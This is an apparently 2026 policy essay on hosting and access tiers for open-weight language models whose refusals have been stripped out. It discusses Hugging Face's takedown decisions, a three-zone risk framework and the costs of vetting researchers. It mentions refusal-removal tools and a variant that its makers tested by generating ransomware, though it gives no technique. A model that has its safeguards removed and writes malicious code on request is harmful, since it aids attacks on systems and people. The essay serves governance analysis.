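In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised in its title as stripped for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3 and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Another account's GLM-5.3 variant, described on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still online. Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

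Hugging Face's rules could support either decision. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the rules dated April 2025, shows that the company can remove content and suspend accounts. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals will write malicious code if asked, but its maker may not have designed it to. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

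A rule about design is easiest to apply when an uploader states the purpose in the title, which may explain the October removal. It doesn't explain why the other model that advertised offensive use stayed up. Hugging Face may act only on the cases it hears about. The company wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it encourages users and repository owners to settle conflicts themselves and intervenes "only when necessary". Anyone can report a model, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, doing so opens a public discussion. Reporting a dangerous variant therefore draws attention to it.

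GitHub's narrower rule bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing technical harm, if the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began. Most stripped models would probably be allowed, because security researchers use them too. Neither site's rule mentions how easily someone else could recreate the content.

If a site removes only the models with the most aggressive titles, uploaders can keep the same weights online under duller names. Novices searching for a hacking model might then have more trouble finding one, which is a small benefit. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a stronger case for removal to Stokel-Walker. He accepted that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thought distributing stripped models to everyone was a different matter.

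Removing a model from one site doesn't remove the copies that people already have. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after changing its policy on likenesses of real people, and that users uploaded about 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth, to Hugging Face. The rest may be on smaller sites or private disks, but they are probably harder to find than before.

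### What the three risk zones imply for variants

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, in which Tse and colleagues describe the four types of misuser, also sorts open-weight models into three zones. It covers the release of the original model, but each zone has consequences for variants.

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". A stripped copy then needs little or no restriction.
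- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting sites. The developer can release the model in stages, let vetted researchers and auditors use it, or offer it through an API while deciding about the weights. A variant's weights should have a tier at least as strict as the original's, since publishing them would in effect publish the model.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. Any variant should stay with its makers or on machines they control.

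A green rating depends on a forecast of what other people could turn the model into, and a capability-elicited variant can show that the forecast was wrong. Tse and colleagues want developers to test a model again after any material change to its training data or post-training methods, and training a dangerous capability into a model changes both. The variant's makers should therefore rate it separately. If a variant of a green model is rated yellow or red, they should restrict it and tell the original developer, whose rating was probably too optimistic.

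GLM-5.3 is a difficult case for the framework. Tse and colleagues cite its release as a good example of staging, but the staged measures stopped protecting the weights once anyone could download them. Full publication therefore makes sense only if Z.ai considered the likely variants green. Anthropic had made the opposite decision with Mythos Preview, which has similar abilities, and limited access to trusted defenders. Each company had a commercial interest in its decision.

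### When to review a tier

A tier chosen in January can be wrong by June, because re-derivation gets cheaper and better models come out. The makers should review it when any of these things happens:

- **The starting model's weights become public.** A variant that nobody could re-derive may then cost a few thousand dollars.
- **Somebody publishes an equivalent.** The makers should test it before they loosen access, since an upload may be broken or much weaker than its description.
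- **A new tool or recipe lowers the cost.** Software that can strip models with more than a trillion parameters would move some variants from the middle row of the table to the top one.
- **A better open model comes out.** The old variant may no longer help anyone do harm that they couldn't do more easily with the new model.
- **The variant gains new tools.** Tse and colleagues list tool use and the ability to work independently among the changes that call for new tests, as well as a change in how the developer releases the model.
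- **Someone leaks or misuses the variant.** The makers can close accounts and stop further downloads, but they can't tighten access to copies that have already left.

Reviews should also follow a fixed schedule, because the makers may miss an event or not want to look for it. AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so a review every three months would usually come before an open model catches up with a variant of a closed one. Once a variant's starting model is open, the makers should also check during the first few weeks, when stripped copies tend to appear.

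It helps to write down in advance which test results would change the access tier. Z.ai announced an approximate publication date before it had finished its safety tests, and a company that has promised a date may find it hard to change its plans after a bad result.

### What vetting costs

Every level between public download and makers-only access requires someone to decide who gets in. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 applications a year and spends four hours on each, checking the applicant's identity, employer and plans. At $100 an hour, the checks cost $40,000 a year.

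Running the variant for outsiders can cost more. A machine that can run a stripped GLM-5.3 costs about $730 a day, which comes to about $38,000 a year for one day a week and about $266,000 a year for continuous service. A practised team would spend less making its own copy than the laboratory would spend on two days of hosting.

A researcher who can re-derive a variant in three days won't wait a month for permission to use someone else's. If ten groups make their own instead, there will be ten more copies, some of them on badly protected university machines. For variants that are easy to re-derive, a quick check of who the applicant is may therefore protect better than a thorough one.

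Vetting also burdens applicants. Independent researchers and people at little-known institutions find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy, and there is no time to apply in an emergency. Delangue said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that open models had let his team respond to the attack on Hugging Face "without asking anyone's permission". A laboratory could give security teams nearly the same freedom by approving them before they need access.

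Laboratories could also share the vetting. If five of them each vet the same 100 researchers, together they spend $200,000, while a common list would cost about $40,000. But one mistaken approval would then give a misuser access to all five laboratories' variants.
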